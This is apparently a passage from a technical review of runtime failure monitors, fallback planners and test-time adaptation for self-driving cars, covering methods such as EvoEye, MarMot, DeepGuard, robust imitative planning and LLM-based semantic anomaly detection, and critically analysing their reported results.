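*EvoEye* describes a monitor that reads the messages between Apollo's modules 20 times a second. It takes the states of detected objects from perception, their forecast paths from prediction, the car's intended path from planning, and the steering, throttle and brake commands from control.

A small neural network turns each module's message into a fixed-length list of numbers. The number of surrounding vehicles varies, so the network encodes each vehicle separately and takes a weighted average of the results. Further layers merge the lists from the four modules, join the latest five frames (a quarter of a second of driving), and produce a risk score between 0 and 1.

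To train the monitor, the researchers labelled every frame of many simulated drives by whether a collision followed within *H* seconds:

*y*ₜ = 1 if 0 < *t*(collision) − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise

They set *H* to 3 seconds, the upper end of the range that earlier studies considered useful for preventing a crash. If a car crashes 20 seconds into a drive, the 60 frames from second 17 onwards count as unsafe and all earlier ones as safe. The simulator supplies the collision time for these labels, but the monitor receives only Apollo's messages, including any perception errors in them.

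The labels don't require anyone to identify the module at fault. They also limit the monitor to one kind of failure, because if a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, all its frames are labeled safe.

### Searching for the monitor's own mistakes

Random simulation produces many drives that the monitor already handles well. After initial training, *EvoEye* therefore searches for drives on which the monitor's scores *ŷ*ₜ are wrong. For a drive *x* with *n* frames, the error is

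*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ|

The search picks an earlier drive at random and either makes a small change to its settings or draws completely new ones. A small change is more likely when the monitor has done badly on similar drives, or well on some and badly on others. To calculate the probability of a small change, the search adds the mean and the standard deviation of the errors on nearby drives, after rescaling them, and divides by the highest such sum anywhere. If the sum is 0.4 near the chosen drive and the highest is 0.5, the probability is 80%. After every 20 new drives, the software retrains the monitor on all the data collected so far and recalculates all the errors, because the old ones were measured on the previous version of the monitor.

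Averaging over the whole drive weakens this measure. A monitor that scored 0 throughout a typical 400-frame highway drive ending in a crash would have an error of only 60/400, or 0.15, while one that scored 0.4 throughout a safe drive would have an error of 0.4. The search can therefore give more weight to mildly raised scores on safe drives than to a crash the monitor missed completely.

All this learning takes place in simulation. The "self-evolving" monitor does not change itself while a car is on the road.

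### Results on Apollo

The tests used the CARLA simulator and two kinds of traffic. On a highway, six other vehicles cut in, overtook and braked, with 20 adjustable settings. At an intersection without a protected turn, five vehicles crossed, turned or merged, with 10 settings. The figures below use a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames.

| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
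| Test drives (with a collision) | 75 (25) | 132 (99) |
| Unsafe frames detected by the best earlier monitor | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Unsafe frames detected by the new monitor | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| The same after six hours of searching and retraining | 56.4% | 75.0% |
| Alarms on unsafe frames, before the search | 21.7% | 71.1% |
| Median warning before a collision, before the search | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

Recall improved by 37.8 and 29.8 percentage points before any self-correction. The monitor raised an alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 at the intersection. It is small, with about 25,000 adjustable numbers, and each check takes 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the driving software issues commands every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

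False alarms are the main problem. The published precision figures imply that the monitor raised at least one alarm in about 42 of the 50 safe highway drives and 26 of the 33 safe intersection drives. A 5% false-alarm rate per frame means about 20 flagged frames in a 400-frame drive. The rate on highway test drives was about 7%, because the researchers had set the threshold on a separate sample. The median highway warning also began more than a second before the period labeled unsafe. Some of those warnings may have detected real danger early, but others were probably luck, since the monitor also raised alarms in most safe drives. On public roads, where collisions are far rarer than in these tests, nearly all alarms would be false at this setting.

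Combining modules improved predictions only modestly. A version using only perception messages had an F1 score of 28.3% on the highway, against 30.1% for the full monitor, and 62.0% against 67.8% at the intersection. The autoencoder, which scored at most 7.5% on the highway, received messages from all four modules but learned only from collision-free driving, so most of the monitor's improvement on the highway seems to come from training on crashes. The modest gain from combining modules doesn't rule out errors building up between them, since the perception messages already describe the traffic that makes such errors dangerous.

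The search for mistakes was worth the effort. The retrained monitor detected 31.2% of the unsafe frames that the initial monitor had missed on the highway, and 47.9% at the intersection. Retraining with six more hours of random drives instead led to only 13.5% and 38.8%. A search for crashes did slightly worse than the random drives, because a crash that the monitor already predicts adds little to its training.

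### Situations outside the simulation

The researchers drew the test drives at random from the same ranges of settings as the training drives. The tests show that the monitor can handle new combinations of speed, position and timing in two known kinds of traffic. They included no pedestrians, flooded roads or lines of cones, so they don't show how it would respond to these. The search is similarly limited because it can find mistakes only within the 20 or 10 settings that engineers chose to vary. Training on the highway and testing at the intersection would have been a harder and more informative test, though still much less varied than the unexpected situations on a public road.

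In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a widely used object detector would miss a person in a photograph. They compared it, again by AUROC, with methods that measure only how unfamiliar an image is.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots a monitor's detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

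AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compare monitors without choosing thresholds, and the result does not depend on how common failures are. For the same reason, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. *EvoEye* reports an AUROC of 0.918 at the intersection, where about four in five safe drives set off an alarm.

On ordinary photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, which was trained on failures, scored 0.929, while three unfamiliarity methods scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. The detector often missed people in images that were not unusual. On cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar kinds of image, the monitor's average fell to 0.803 and the best unfamiliarity method rose to 0.689, which cut the monitor's lead from 0.386 to 0.114.

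The monitor also improved detection less on images of rain, snow and fog. When it rejected the ordinary photographs it classified as unsafe, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the rest, up from 64.3% without the monitor. On the bad-weather images, the increase was only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The images were not driving scenes, but the results are a good reason to expect a crash monitor to do worse on situations unlike its training data. A car could run both types of monitor because they fail under somewhat different conditions, but their false alarms would add up.

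### Outputs or internal signals

Monitoring messages between modules is harder if the car has a single end-to-end planner. In Advani's audit of one such planner, VAD, a monitor using 24 numbers from the planner's ordinary inputs and outputs predicted failure better than one using 512 numbers from inside it (an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.868). A monitor given both sets scored 0.917, so the internal signals added nothing measurable.

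However, a planned path counted as a failure only if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. A monitor that receives the planned path already has one of the two paths being compared. A path that failed may also have been safe, since much of the disagreement was about when the car would reach a point rather than which way it would go.

Advani therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on surroundings the simpler monitor could not observe. For paths that touched the road's edge when the human's did not, the monitor using the outputs again did better, scoring 0.818 against 0.780 for the one using internal signals. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the two monitors scored almost the same, at 0.703 and 0.705. The outputs were thus still as good a source as the internal signals, but neither predicted near misses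 well, and near misses matter much more for safety than departures from a human's path.

Another test in the audit confirms that a monitor can score well just by detecting turns. The test counted a failure when the planned direction of travel differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The driving command alone, such as "turn left", scored 0.795 because differences that large are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance.

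The audit covers only two learned models and fairly simple monitors, so a better method might still find something useful in the internal signals. Even so, researchers who propose using these signals should first show that the car's speed and planned path are not enough to predict failures.

### Checking a network against itself

Monitors trained on failures need examples of failure. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, avoid this with a method from software testing. If engineers don't know the right output for an input, they may still know how the output should change when they change the input. For a car that follows a lane with a central camera, mirroring the image should reverse the steering. The monitor, MarMot, passes each image *x* and its mirror image *x*′ through the same driving network and adds the two steering angles:

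*u* = |*s*(*x*) + *s*(*x*′)|

Suppose the network steers 5 degrees right. If it steers 4.8 degrees left on the mirrored image, *u* is 0.2. If it steers only 1 degree left, *u* is 4, and at least one of the steering angles must be wrong. MarMot smooths the score over ten frames and raises an alarm when it exceeds the highest value from normal driving by more than 10%. Four other checks darken the image, blur it, change its contrast or add noise, none of which should alter the steering. Each check requires only one extra run of the driving network.

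The group tested MarMot on a small rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits at up to 0.4 m/s. With the mirror check, it raised an alarm before 35% to 65% of the failures caused by altered images or changes to the track, depending on the circuit and the kind of change. The best version of SelfOracle did so before 11% to 27%. MarMot detected every failure of driving networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly, while SelfOracle, which checks only the images, detected at most 12%. But the badly trained networks usually drove for 20 to 40 seconds before leaving the track, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the other failures, and a single alarm at any point counted as a success.

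The mirror check was also too sensitive, raising false alarms 8% to 53% of the time on laps with milder disturbances, which the rover completed without trouble. The results partly reversed in the Udacity simulator, where SelfOracle detected all the failures in bad weather and the mirror check detected 54%. The contrast check did best on badly trained networks, detecting 88% of failures. Engineers would have to test which check suits their system.

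In those tests, an ensemble of ten networks detected only 26% of the failures caused by weather and 22% of those caused by bad training, whereas Grewal and colleagues' ensembles predicted about 94% of failures in the same simulator. The two groups set their thresholds differently, which probably explains part of the gap.

A network can be consistent and still be wrong, since one that overlooks a pedestrian in both the original and the mirrored image passes the check. The mirror relation also does not hold in ordinary traffic, where vehicles keep to one side, signs contain text and, as Ayerdi and colleagues point out, drivers are usually allowed to overtake on only one side. A full driving system would need other relations. One might be that a distant parked car should not affect the path. For models that explain themselves in words, another might be that the stated reasoning should match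 the path.

### Learning after deployment

A monitor can become outdated when engineers update the driving software or when conditions change. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues designed one that keeps learning (*Streaming Failure Forecasting*, 2026). They built it for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. They did not test it on cars.

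Most of the monitor is a neural network that summarises the robot's situation as a list of numbers *z* and stays fixed after its initial training. Only the final weights θ, which turn the list into a risk score θ·*z*, keep changing. When the robot finishes a task, the software adjusts these weights to bring past scores closer to the outcomes (1 for failure, 0 for success). A penalty, *a*‖θ − θ₀‖², keeps the weights near their original values θ₀ until enough outcomes have accumulated. The calculation needs only running totals, so the software does not have to store past tasks.

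The alarm threshold τ adapts separately. An alarm can be false only if the task succeeds, so the threshold moves only after successes:

τ ← τ + η(*A* − α)

*A* is 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 if it did not, α is the target false alarm rate, and η sets the step size. With the study's values of α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine such successes offset one false alarm, which keeps the long-run false alarm rate near one in ten.

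In simulation, between 8.2% and 8.9% of successful tasks set off a false alarm. But when the lighting and the objects' colours changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The robot failed most of its tasks under some of these combined changes, which left few successes for adjusting the threshold. The guarantee also covers only the average over a long run, so one difficult condition can have far too many false alarms even when the average is acceptable.

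The group then replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task and the version of the controlling model changed without warning. After a change, the learning monitor had an average AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.536 for a copy that stayed fixed. Before any change, when conditions were stable, the learning monitor did worse than the fixed copy, at 0.56 against 0.62. Both figures after the change are low for a safety device, and there were too few real runs to measure false alarms.

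The method would be hard to transfer to cars because it needs a steady supply of failures. A robot arm may drop an object several times an hour without much harm, but a car should almost never crash. Engineers could use hard braking or near misses instead, but those are less reliable signs that the software was wrong. Jadhav and colleagues also assume that the monitor only observes. If a car slows down after an alarm and nothing happens, it is unclear whether the alarm was false or the slowing prevented a crash.

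## Changing the plan or the model while driving

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the managing system has to change something. The mildest option is to leave the driving software unchanged and restrict what the car does, for instance by slowing it down. The system can also plan a path that allows for the software's uncertainty. The most ambitious option is to retrain the driving network during the drive to handle the new conditions better. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in simulation.

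### Braking in proportion to the alarm

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) adds graded responses to a monitor much like SelfOracle. The size of the error in the rebuilt camera image determines how strongly the system intervenes.

| Rebuilding error | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.059 | Wait for the error to pass; above 0.055, warn the human driver |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Also reduce speed |
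| 0.069 or more | Also brake to a stop and hand control to the human driver |

The limits come from watching simulated cars, which had most of their collisions when the error was above 0.069. The group tested the design on the three tracks of the Udacity simulator, with three steering networks trained in sunny weather. During the tests the simulator added rain, snow, fog or changing light. A failure meant hitting the roadside or leaving the lane. These are the results for the best autoencoder:

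| Driving network | Failures predicted | Predicted failures prevented | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 93% | 91% | 26% |
| DAVE-2 | 83% | 88% | 37% |
| Epoch | 80% | 89% | 40% |

The system prevented between 71% and 85% of all failures, calculated by multiplying the first two percentages. That is a good result for such simple responses. But most of the alarms were false, and a false alarm at the top level causes an emergency stop. The test did not penalise these stops, because a stationary car does not leave its lane or hit the roadside.

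The rebuilding error is also a poor guide to how hard the car should brake. It measures how strange the image is but ignores the car's speed and what is in its path. A car crawling through fog would get the same response as one travelling through it at 30 mph. A speed cap calculated from how far the car can see, as in the earlier fog example, avoids this problem. The strongest response needs a human driver, which a robotaxi does not have.

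### When caution is the hazard

An unnecessary stop can cause a crash. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a false alarm, and the driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first about 3 seconds after the first starts braking, at a closing speed of about 9 m/s (20 mph). If the first car had slowed at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind would have had room to stop.

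In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) measured another drawback of caution, that the car hardly moves. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. It scores a planner's path for the next four seconds on collisions, staying on the drivable road, progress, comfort and how close the car comes to a collision. They added a fallback layer to a strong planner. Whenever the planner's uncertainty passed a threshold, the layer replaced the planned path with the most similar of 20 paths that were safe on average.

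The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7, depending on how the group measured uncertainty. Progress fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and the overall score fell from 90.3 to between 63 and 66. Such low progress implies that the layer replaced most of the planner's paths, so the result is mainly evidence against an oversensitive trigger. A fallback that acted rarely would reduce progress and the overall score much less. The collision score may also overstate the cautious car's safety, because it counts only at-fault collisions, and a car hit from behind after a needless stop is usually not at fault.

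### Choosing a path that several models accept

A car can be cautious without stopping if it can find a path that is acceptable under every plausible reading of the scene. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this idea called robust imitative planning. It measures model uncertainty by how much an ensemble of models disagrees, and uses that disagreement to help choose the path as well as to raise an alarm.

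Each network *k* in the ensemble learns from recordings of expert driving. Given the sensor data *x*, it estimates how likely an expert would be to take a path *y*. It builds this likelihood one time step at a time, from a normal distribution for the next position given the positions so far. The planner works with the logarithm, log *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*), which is higher for paths that look more like expert driving. The variance of these scores across the ensemble shows how much the networks disagree about a path:

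*u*(*y*) = Varₖ[log *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*)]

A high variance signals an unfamiliar scene. To choose a path, the planner scores each candidate by the network that likes it least, and takes the path with the best such score:

*y*\* = argmax over *y* of minₖ log *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*)

The full version adds a term that favours paths ending near the destination. A milder rule replaces the minimum with the average over the networks. In an invented example, three networks score three paths:

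| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst score | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −12 | −12 | −5.0 | 24.7 |
| B | −2 | −1.5 | −11 | −11 | −4.8 | 19.1 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4.3 | 0.2 |

Used alone, model 1 would select A and model 2 would select B. Model 3 rates both as very unlike expert driving. The scores are logarithms, so model 3's likelihood for A is about 60,000 times lower than model 1's. Only model 3 ranks C first, but none of the models rates it as very unlike expert driving, and both the worst-case rule and the average rule select it.

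The two rules can choose different paths. If model 3 gave A a score of −9, A's average would rise to −4.0 and the average rule would choose A, while the worst-case rule would still choose C. The better choice then depends on why model 3 scored A so low. It may have detected a real hazard that the other two missed, or it may be a badly trained network that gives good paths low scores.

In practice, the planner starts with a path and adjusts it repeatedly to improve the score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a library of 64 stored paths, which was 20 times as fast. It worked equally well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, probably because those scenes called for paths not in the library.

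### Results on unfamiliar roads

The group tested the method on CARNOVEL, a benchmark it built in the CARLA simulator. The driving networks learn from demonstrations in one simulated town and then drive on kinds of road that the town lacks. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The "single model" below uses the same kind of network without an ensemble.

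| Situation | Runs | Single model | Average rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Both rules beat the single model in every situation, and neither is clearly better. The improvement seems to come from caution and not just from having more networks. When the planner followed whichever network was most optimistic about each path, it completed only 6% of the roundabout runs.

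The method still failed on most roundabouts and on more than a third of the runs in the busy town, where an older method that received true positions directly from the simulator matched its 65% success rate. On the unusual turns, the average rule also led to more violations per kilometre than the single model, but the results varied too widely for this difference to mean much.

The roundabouts show the limits of relying on disagreement. None of the networks had encountered a roundabout, and training more networks in the same town would not add that knowledge. If all of them rate a dangerous path highly, even its lowest score is high, and the planner chooses that path. The rule works when at least one network has learned something that leads it to give the path a low score. Training the networks on different data or with different sensors should make shared gaps less common, but they would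 still lack experience of any situation that none of them had encountered.

The ensemble's variance still helped to identify coming crashes, while the single model's own score did not. Filos and colleagues tested this by collecting 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and checking the uncertainty four seconds before impact.

### Asking an expert and learning from the answer

When no path is acceptable, the software can request help. Filos and colleagues extended their planner into AdaRIP, which also learns from the answer. At each step, AdaRIP finds its best path and computes the variance *u*. If *u* is below a threshold, the car follows that path. Otherwise, the software requests a path from an expert, and the car follows it. The software stores the expert's path with the sensor data and updates the networks on all the stored examples, then continues driving with the updated networks.

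The car asks the expert for demonstrations only where its model uncertainty is high, which should make good use of the expert's time. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the original planner did worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations.

However, the expert in these tests was the simulator's own autopilot, which, unlike a person, can answer instantly and within the control loop. If the variance rises four seconds before a crash and a person needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and respond, the answer comes a second too late. The networks might still learn from it, but it would not protect the car. A distracted person, like the operator in Tempe, would take even longer. If the car stops while it waits, its safety depends on the stop rather than the answer, and stopping has its own problems, as does remote assistance.

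Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They did not try to solve either problem.

### Updating the network without an expert

Test-time adaptation updates a network during use without an expert, using incoming data that nobody has labelled. Because the software has no correct answers to learn from, it usually relies on the network's own confidence instead. A network often becomes less confident in fog or heavy noise, so the method adjusts it until it is confident again.

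Centaur, the method Sima and colleagues tested against their fallback layer, works this way. Its planner scores thousands of possible paths. The software groups a sample of them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and measures how evenly the scores are spread across the groups. An even spread means the planner is uncertain. The software then uses the last four frames to change the planner slightly and make the spread less even.

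Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) present a more elaborate method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation*. They add a check on the planner because a network can become confidently wrong. The software takes these steps for each new frame.

1. It measures how undecided the perception outputs are. If the network gives a probability *q* that an object is, say, a pedestrian, the entropy is −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*). This is 0.67 for a probability of 60% and 0.20 for 95%. The software averages the entropy over all such outputs.
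2. It runs the planner again on an earlier frame and compares the position planned for the present moment with where the car actually is. If the two are half a metre apart, the squared error is 0.25.
3. It adds the two numbers and calculates how to change the network to reduce the sum. It may change only the scale and offset values in certain layers, which make up about one in 10,000 of the network's adjustable numbers. (The paper's text gives 0.11%, but its own counts work out to about a tenth of that.)
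4. It limits each changed value to within 0.005 of a running average of that value.
5. It repeats the position check with the changed network. If the error has fallen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old values.
6. It moves the running average a fifth of the way towards the values it has kept, and plans the next path.

For example, suppose one value and its running average are both 1.000, and step 3 proposes 1.012. Step 4 reduces this to 1.005. If the position error then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 metres, the software keeps 1.005 and the running average moves to 1.001. At the next frame, the value can rise to 1.006. The limit therefore slows the drift but doesn't cap it, and after 100 frames in the same direction the average could move by 0.1.

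One cycle took 20 milliseconds on average on a data-centre processor. The slowest planner needed 47.

### How much driving the updates recover

Centaur raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 92.6, while human drivers' paths score 94.8. On 229 harder scenes that the group selected, the score rose from 56.5 to 74.1. These gains are large, but Centaur's sample of paths favours those with high average benchmark scores over the test scenes, information that a car on the road would not have. The score for yielding, for example to pedestrians, also fell from 71.6 to 59.3, although only 11 scenes tested it.

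Fang and colleagues mostly report a recovery rate, the share of the damage that adaptation repairs:

*R* = (error with noise − error after adapting) / (error with noise − error with clear images)

UniAD, an end-to-end planner, planned paths that were on average 0.94 metres from a human driver's path with clear camera images and 1.38 metres away with heavy artificial noise in the images. Adaptation reduced the distance with noisy images to 1.25 metres, so *R* = 0.13/0.44, or about 30%. It also reduced the planned paths' collision rate with noisy images from 0.95% to 0.72%, compared with 0.29% with clear images.

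Across six planners, the average recovery was 36% for path error and 30% for collisions. The path-error average was raised considerably by one planner, whose error had grown by only about 2 centimetres under noise and where adaptation repaired 95% of that increase. The other five averaged 25%. When a planner trained only in Boston drove in three districts of Singapore, the method repaired 10% to 36% of the extra path error.

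In all these tests the planner only proposed paths for recorded scenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls a test open-loop if the planner gets no feedback and the traffic does not react, even when a simulator computes the scores. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) views NAVSIM more favourably, noting that its scores correlate strongly with results from closed-loop tests, in which the software actually drives. But a correlation across planners does not guarantee that a small gain from adapting one planner will hold on the road.

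Fang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on ten simulated routes from Bench2Drive, in which other traffic reacts to the car. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

| Planner | Score, clear images | Score, noise | Score, noise and adaptation | Routes with a collision, noise | Same, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55 | 39 | 44 | 7 | 7 |
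| TCP-traj | 55 | 52 | 56 | 7 | 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 83 | 41 | 45 | 8 | 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73 | 50 | 59 | 7 | 4 |
| SimLingo | 89 | 69 | 74 | 4 | 3 |

Adaptation improved every score, but the cars still had collisions on 28 of the 50 runs, compared with 33 without adaptation and 18 with clear images. A car that crashes on more than half of its runs should not keep driving, even with adaptation. The true benefit of adapting is probably smaller than reported, because where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one that scored best after adapting.

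The method suits the noise, fog and snow in these tests because they affect the whole image and last for many frames. In the recorded scenes, adaptation brought no improvement during the first five frames, or about two and a half seconds at the dataset's usual frame rate. Adaptation is unlikely to help with a wall across the road or an officer's hand signal.

### Updates that reinforce errors

An update that rewards confidence will also reinforce confident mistakes. Sima and colleagues show a scene in which the planner strongly preferred a bad path, and adaptation did not change its choice. Relying on confidence alone also worked poorly in the tests on UniAD. Older adaptation methods that used only the entropy of the perception outputs removed at most 9% of the path error and 17% of the collisions. Adding the position check to the same methods raised the best results to 16% and 33%.

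The position check can also mislead. When Fang and colleagues used it without the entropy term, path error fell but collisions became slightly more common than with no adaptation. A path can be closer to the human driver's on average and still pass through another car. The check also depends on knowing the car's position accurately. With positioning errors of about 1 metre, adaptation repaired 57% of UniAD's path error. It repaired 4% with errors of 2 metres and none with errors of 4 metres.

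A more basic weakness is that, when the software drives, the check can detect that the car did not follow its plan but not that the plan was bad. Recorded scenes hide this weakness because the car's actual position is where a human driver took it, so the check pulls the planner towards good driving. When the software drives, the car's position results from the planner's own decisions. If the planner steers into a closed lane and the car ends up exactly where planned, the error in step 2 is zero. This weakness may partly explain why two of the five planners in the closed-loop test had as many collisions after adapting as before.

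The safeguards in steps 4 to 6 help, although some scenes still got worse with them. During part of one scene, they raised a planner's recovery rate from −28%, which is worse than if it had never adapted, to 26%.

A car can improve its planned path while driving and leave the network unchanged. A mistake then affects only the current path, whereas a bad change to the network affects every later path until something reverses it. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization* describes a search for a better path at each moment, which raised the scores of several planners on NAVSIM and of one in a closed-loop simulator. But the search depends on how it scores paths, and if those scores are wrong in an unfamiliar scene, more searching will not help.

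### Losing old skills

A network uses many of the same parameters in every situation, so changing them to improve its driving in one situation can make it worse in another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ContinualDrive* for updates that engineers make between drives. They updated two trained planners on recordings of human driving, one group of scenarios at a time, using four methods. After each series of updates, they compared the updated planner with the original in closed-loop simulation.

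None of the 24 series produced a measurable improvement. For one of the planners, PlanTF, the updated version had a lower path error than the original in 6 of 12 series, so a developer who judged updates by path error would have approved half of them. But the updated version's closed-loop score was lower in all 12, and across those series the updates turned 146 passes into failures and only 56 failures into passes.

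For the other planner, one group of recordings, labelled "stationary", caused most of the drop in performance. When the planner trained on this group last, using an update method with no protection against forgetting, its closed-loop score fell from 0.82 before the series of updates to 0.32 after it. Mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group kept the score at 0.83. When the stationary group came first, there were no earlier examples to mix in and the protection failed, but the next update reversed most of the drop.

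The main test used only 56 scenarios, too few to detect small gains reliably. On a larger set of 630, all eight updated planners tested scored below the originals. Training on all the groups at once avoided much of the loss but still did not beat the original planners, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The training recipe may be part of the cause.

These results are discouraging for updates made inside a car, because Li and colleagues had human demonstrations to learn from and plenty of time. However, they also trained on each group for far longer than a test-time method does. Fang and colleagues change very few parameters, and in their tests on clear images, where the method was not needed, path error and collisions still fell slightly.

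Fang and colleagues also restored the original network at the end of each recorded scene, which prevents permanent forgetting. A car on a long drive has no such endpoint, so it would have to recognise when the fog has lifted and then discard what it has learned. The researchers leave for future work the question of when to start, pause and resume adapting. Nobody has time to test the changed network before it takes control, so engineers would have to show in advance that every change the method could make is safe.

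## Using language models to interpret unfamiliar scenes

A car can detect every object correctly and still misread what the objects mean together, and adapting its network to fog or noise does not help with this. One Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a lorry on the road was carrying unlit traffic lights. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images may miss the lorry scene, since lorries and traffic lights are both common in training data.

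A person knows at once that traffic lights on a lorry are cargo. The group claims that a large language model learns enough of this general knowledge from a vast range of human writing to recognise the situation without any driving example of it.

One test of this approach used the CARLA simulator. Twice a second, an object detector listed the objects in the camera image and their surroundings, and a language model checked the list for anything that could confuse the car. The model flagged 92% of the 50 anomalies at least once while they were in view. It also raised false alarms on 22% of the observations with no anomaly in view. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false alarm rate, 21%, but detected only 48% of the anomalies.

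Most of the language model's errors came from bad descriptions. With true descriptions from the simulator, it detected all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%, though at two checks a second that still means a false alarm about every six seconds. A car would need a monitor of model uncertainty as well, because the language model flagged only 9% of the object detector's own mistakes, while an uncertainty monitor flagged 80% at a similar false alarm rate.

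Counting an anomaly as detected after a single flag is a lenient standard. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, scored a newer model, GPT-4o, frame by frame on the same kinds of simulated scene. GPT-4o flagged 62% of the frames with an out-of-place object such as an elephant, but only 30% of those with traffic lights on a lorry and 12% of those with a stop sign on a billboard. Its false alarm rate was 3%. A 12% chance per frame would give a 72% chance of at least one flag in ten frames if the frames were independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the true chance is probably much lower.

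### A fast check and a slow answer

Large language models are also slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason step by step and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car at 20 m/s would travel 62 metres in the first case and 378 metres in the second. Their design, AESOP, therefore uses language models at two speeds.

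The fast part turns each scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with stored ones from earlier normal operation. It uses the same measure of direction as Keser and colleagues' image monitor, but looks for the single closest match instead of comparing with an average. It raises an alarm when that match is poorer than the closest matches for 95% of normal observations. The fast part and the object detector together take about a twentieth of a second on a small onboard computer.

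The alarm starts the slow part, in which a large language model receives the description and a numbered list of possible interventions. The model returns the number of one intervention, or 0 to carry on, so an unusual but harmless scene need not end the journey.

Meanwhile, the planner has to keep every option on the list available. It computes a separate recovery plan for each intervention, and it requires all these plans to use identical commands *u* for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest the answer may take:

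*u*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ⱼ(*k*) for the first *K* steps and any two recovery plans *i* and *j*

After that the plans may separate, but each must reach its safe region within *T* steps, where *T* is greater than *K*. The vehicle can follow the shared beginning without knowing which plan it will need.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s detects something odd 70 metres ahead, a language model takes 3 seconds to interpret it, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the car holds its speed while waiting, it travels 60 metres and needs another 33 to stop, for a total of 93. If it instead slows at 1.8 m/s² from the start, it travels 52 metres while waiting and can stop in another 18, or continue if the way is safe. If the answer took 18.9 seconds, as with GPT-4, the car would have to stop, or nearly stop, before the answer arrived.

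Sinha and colleagues tested the complete design on drones. In 500 simulated scenarios, with *K* set to 1.5 seconds and *T* to 4 seconds, the drone always reached the region that the language model selected. A planner that prepared recovery plans but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. A real drone diverted to another landing place when its own was occupied. It also landed normally when an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast alarm.

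The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the chosen region, but the choice could still be wrong. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 flagged 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones as needing intervention. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the answer arrives within *K* steps and that the recovery regions remain safe. An empty field usually remains safe, but another vehicle may already have stopped on a road's hard shoulder.

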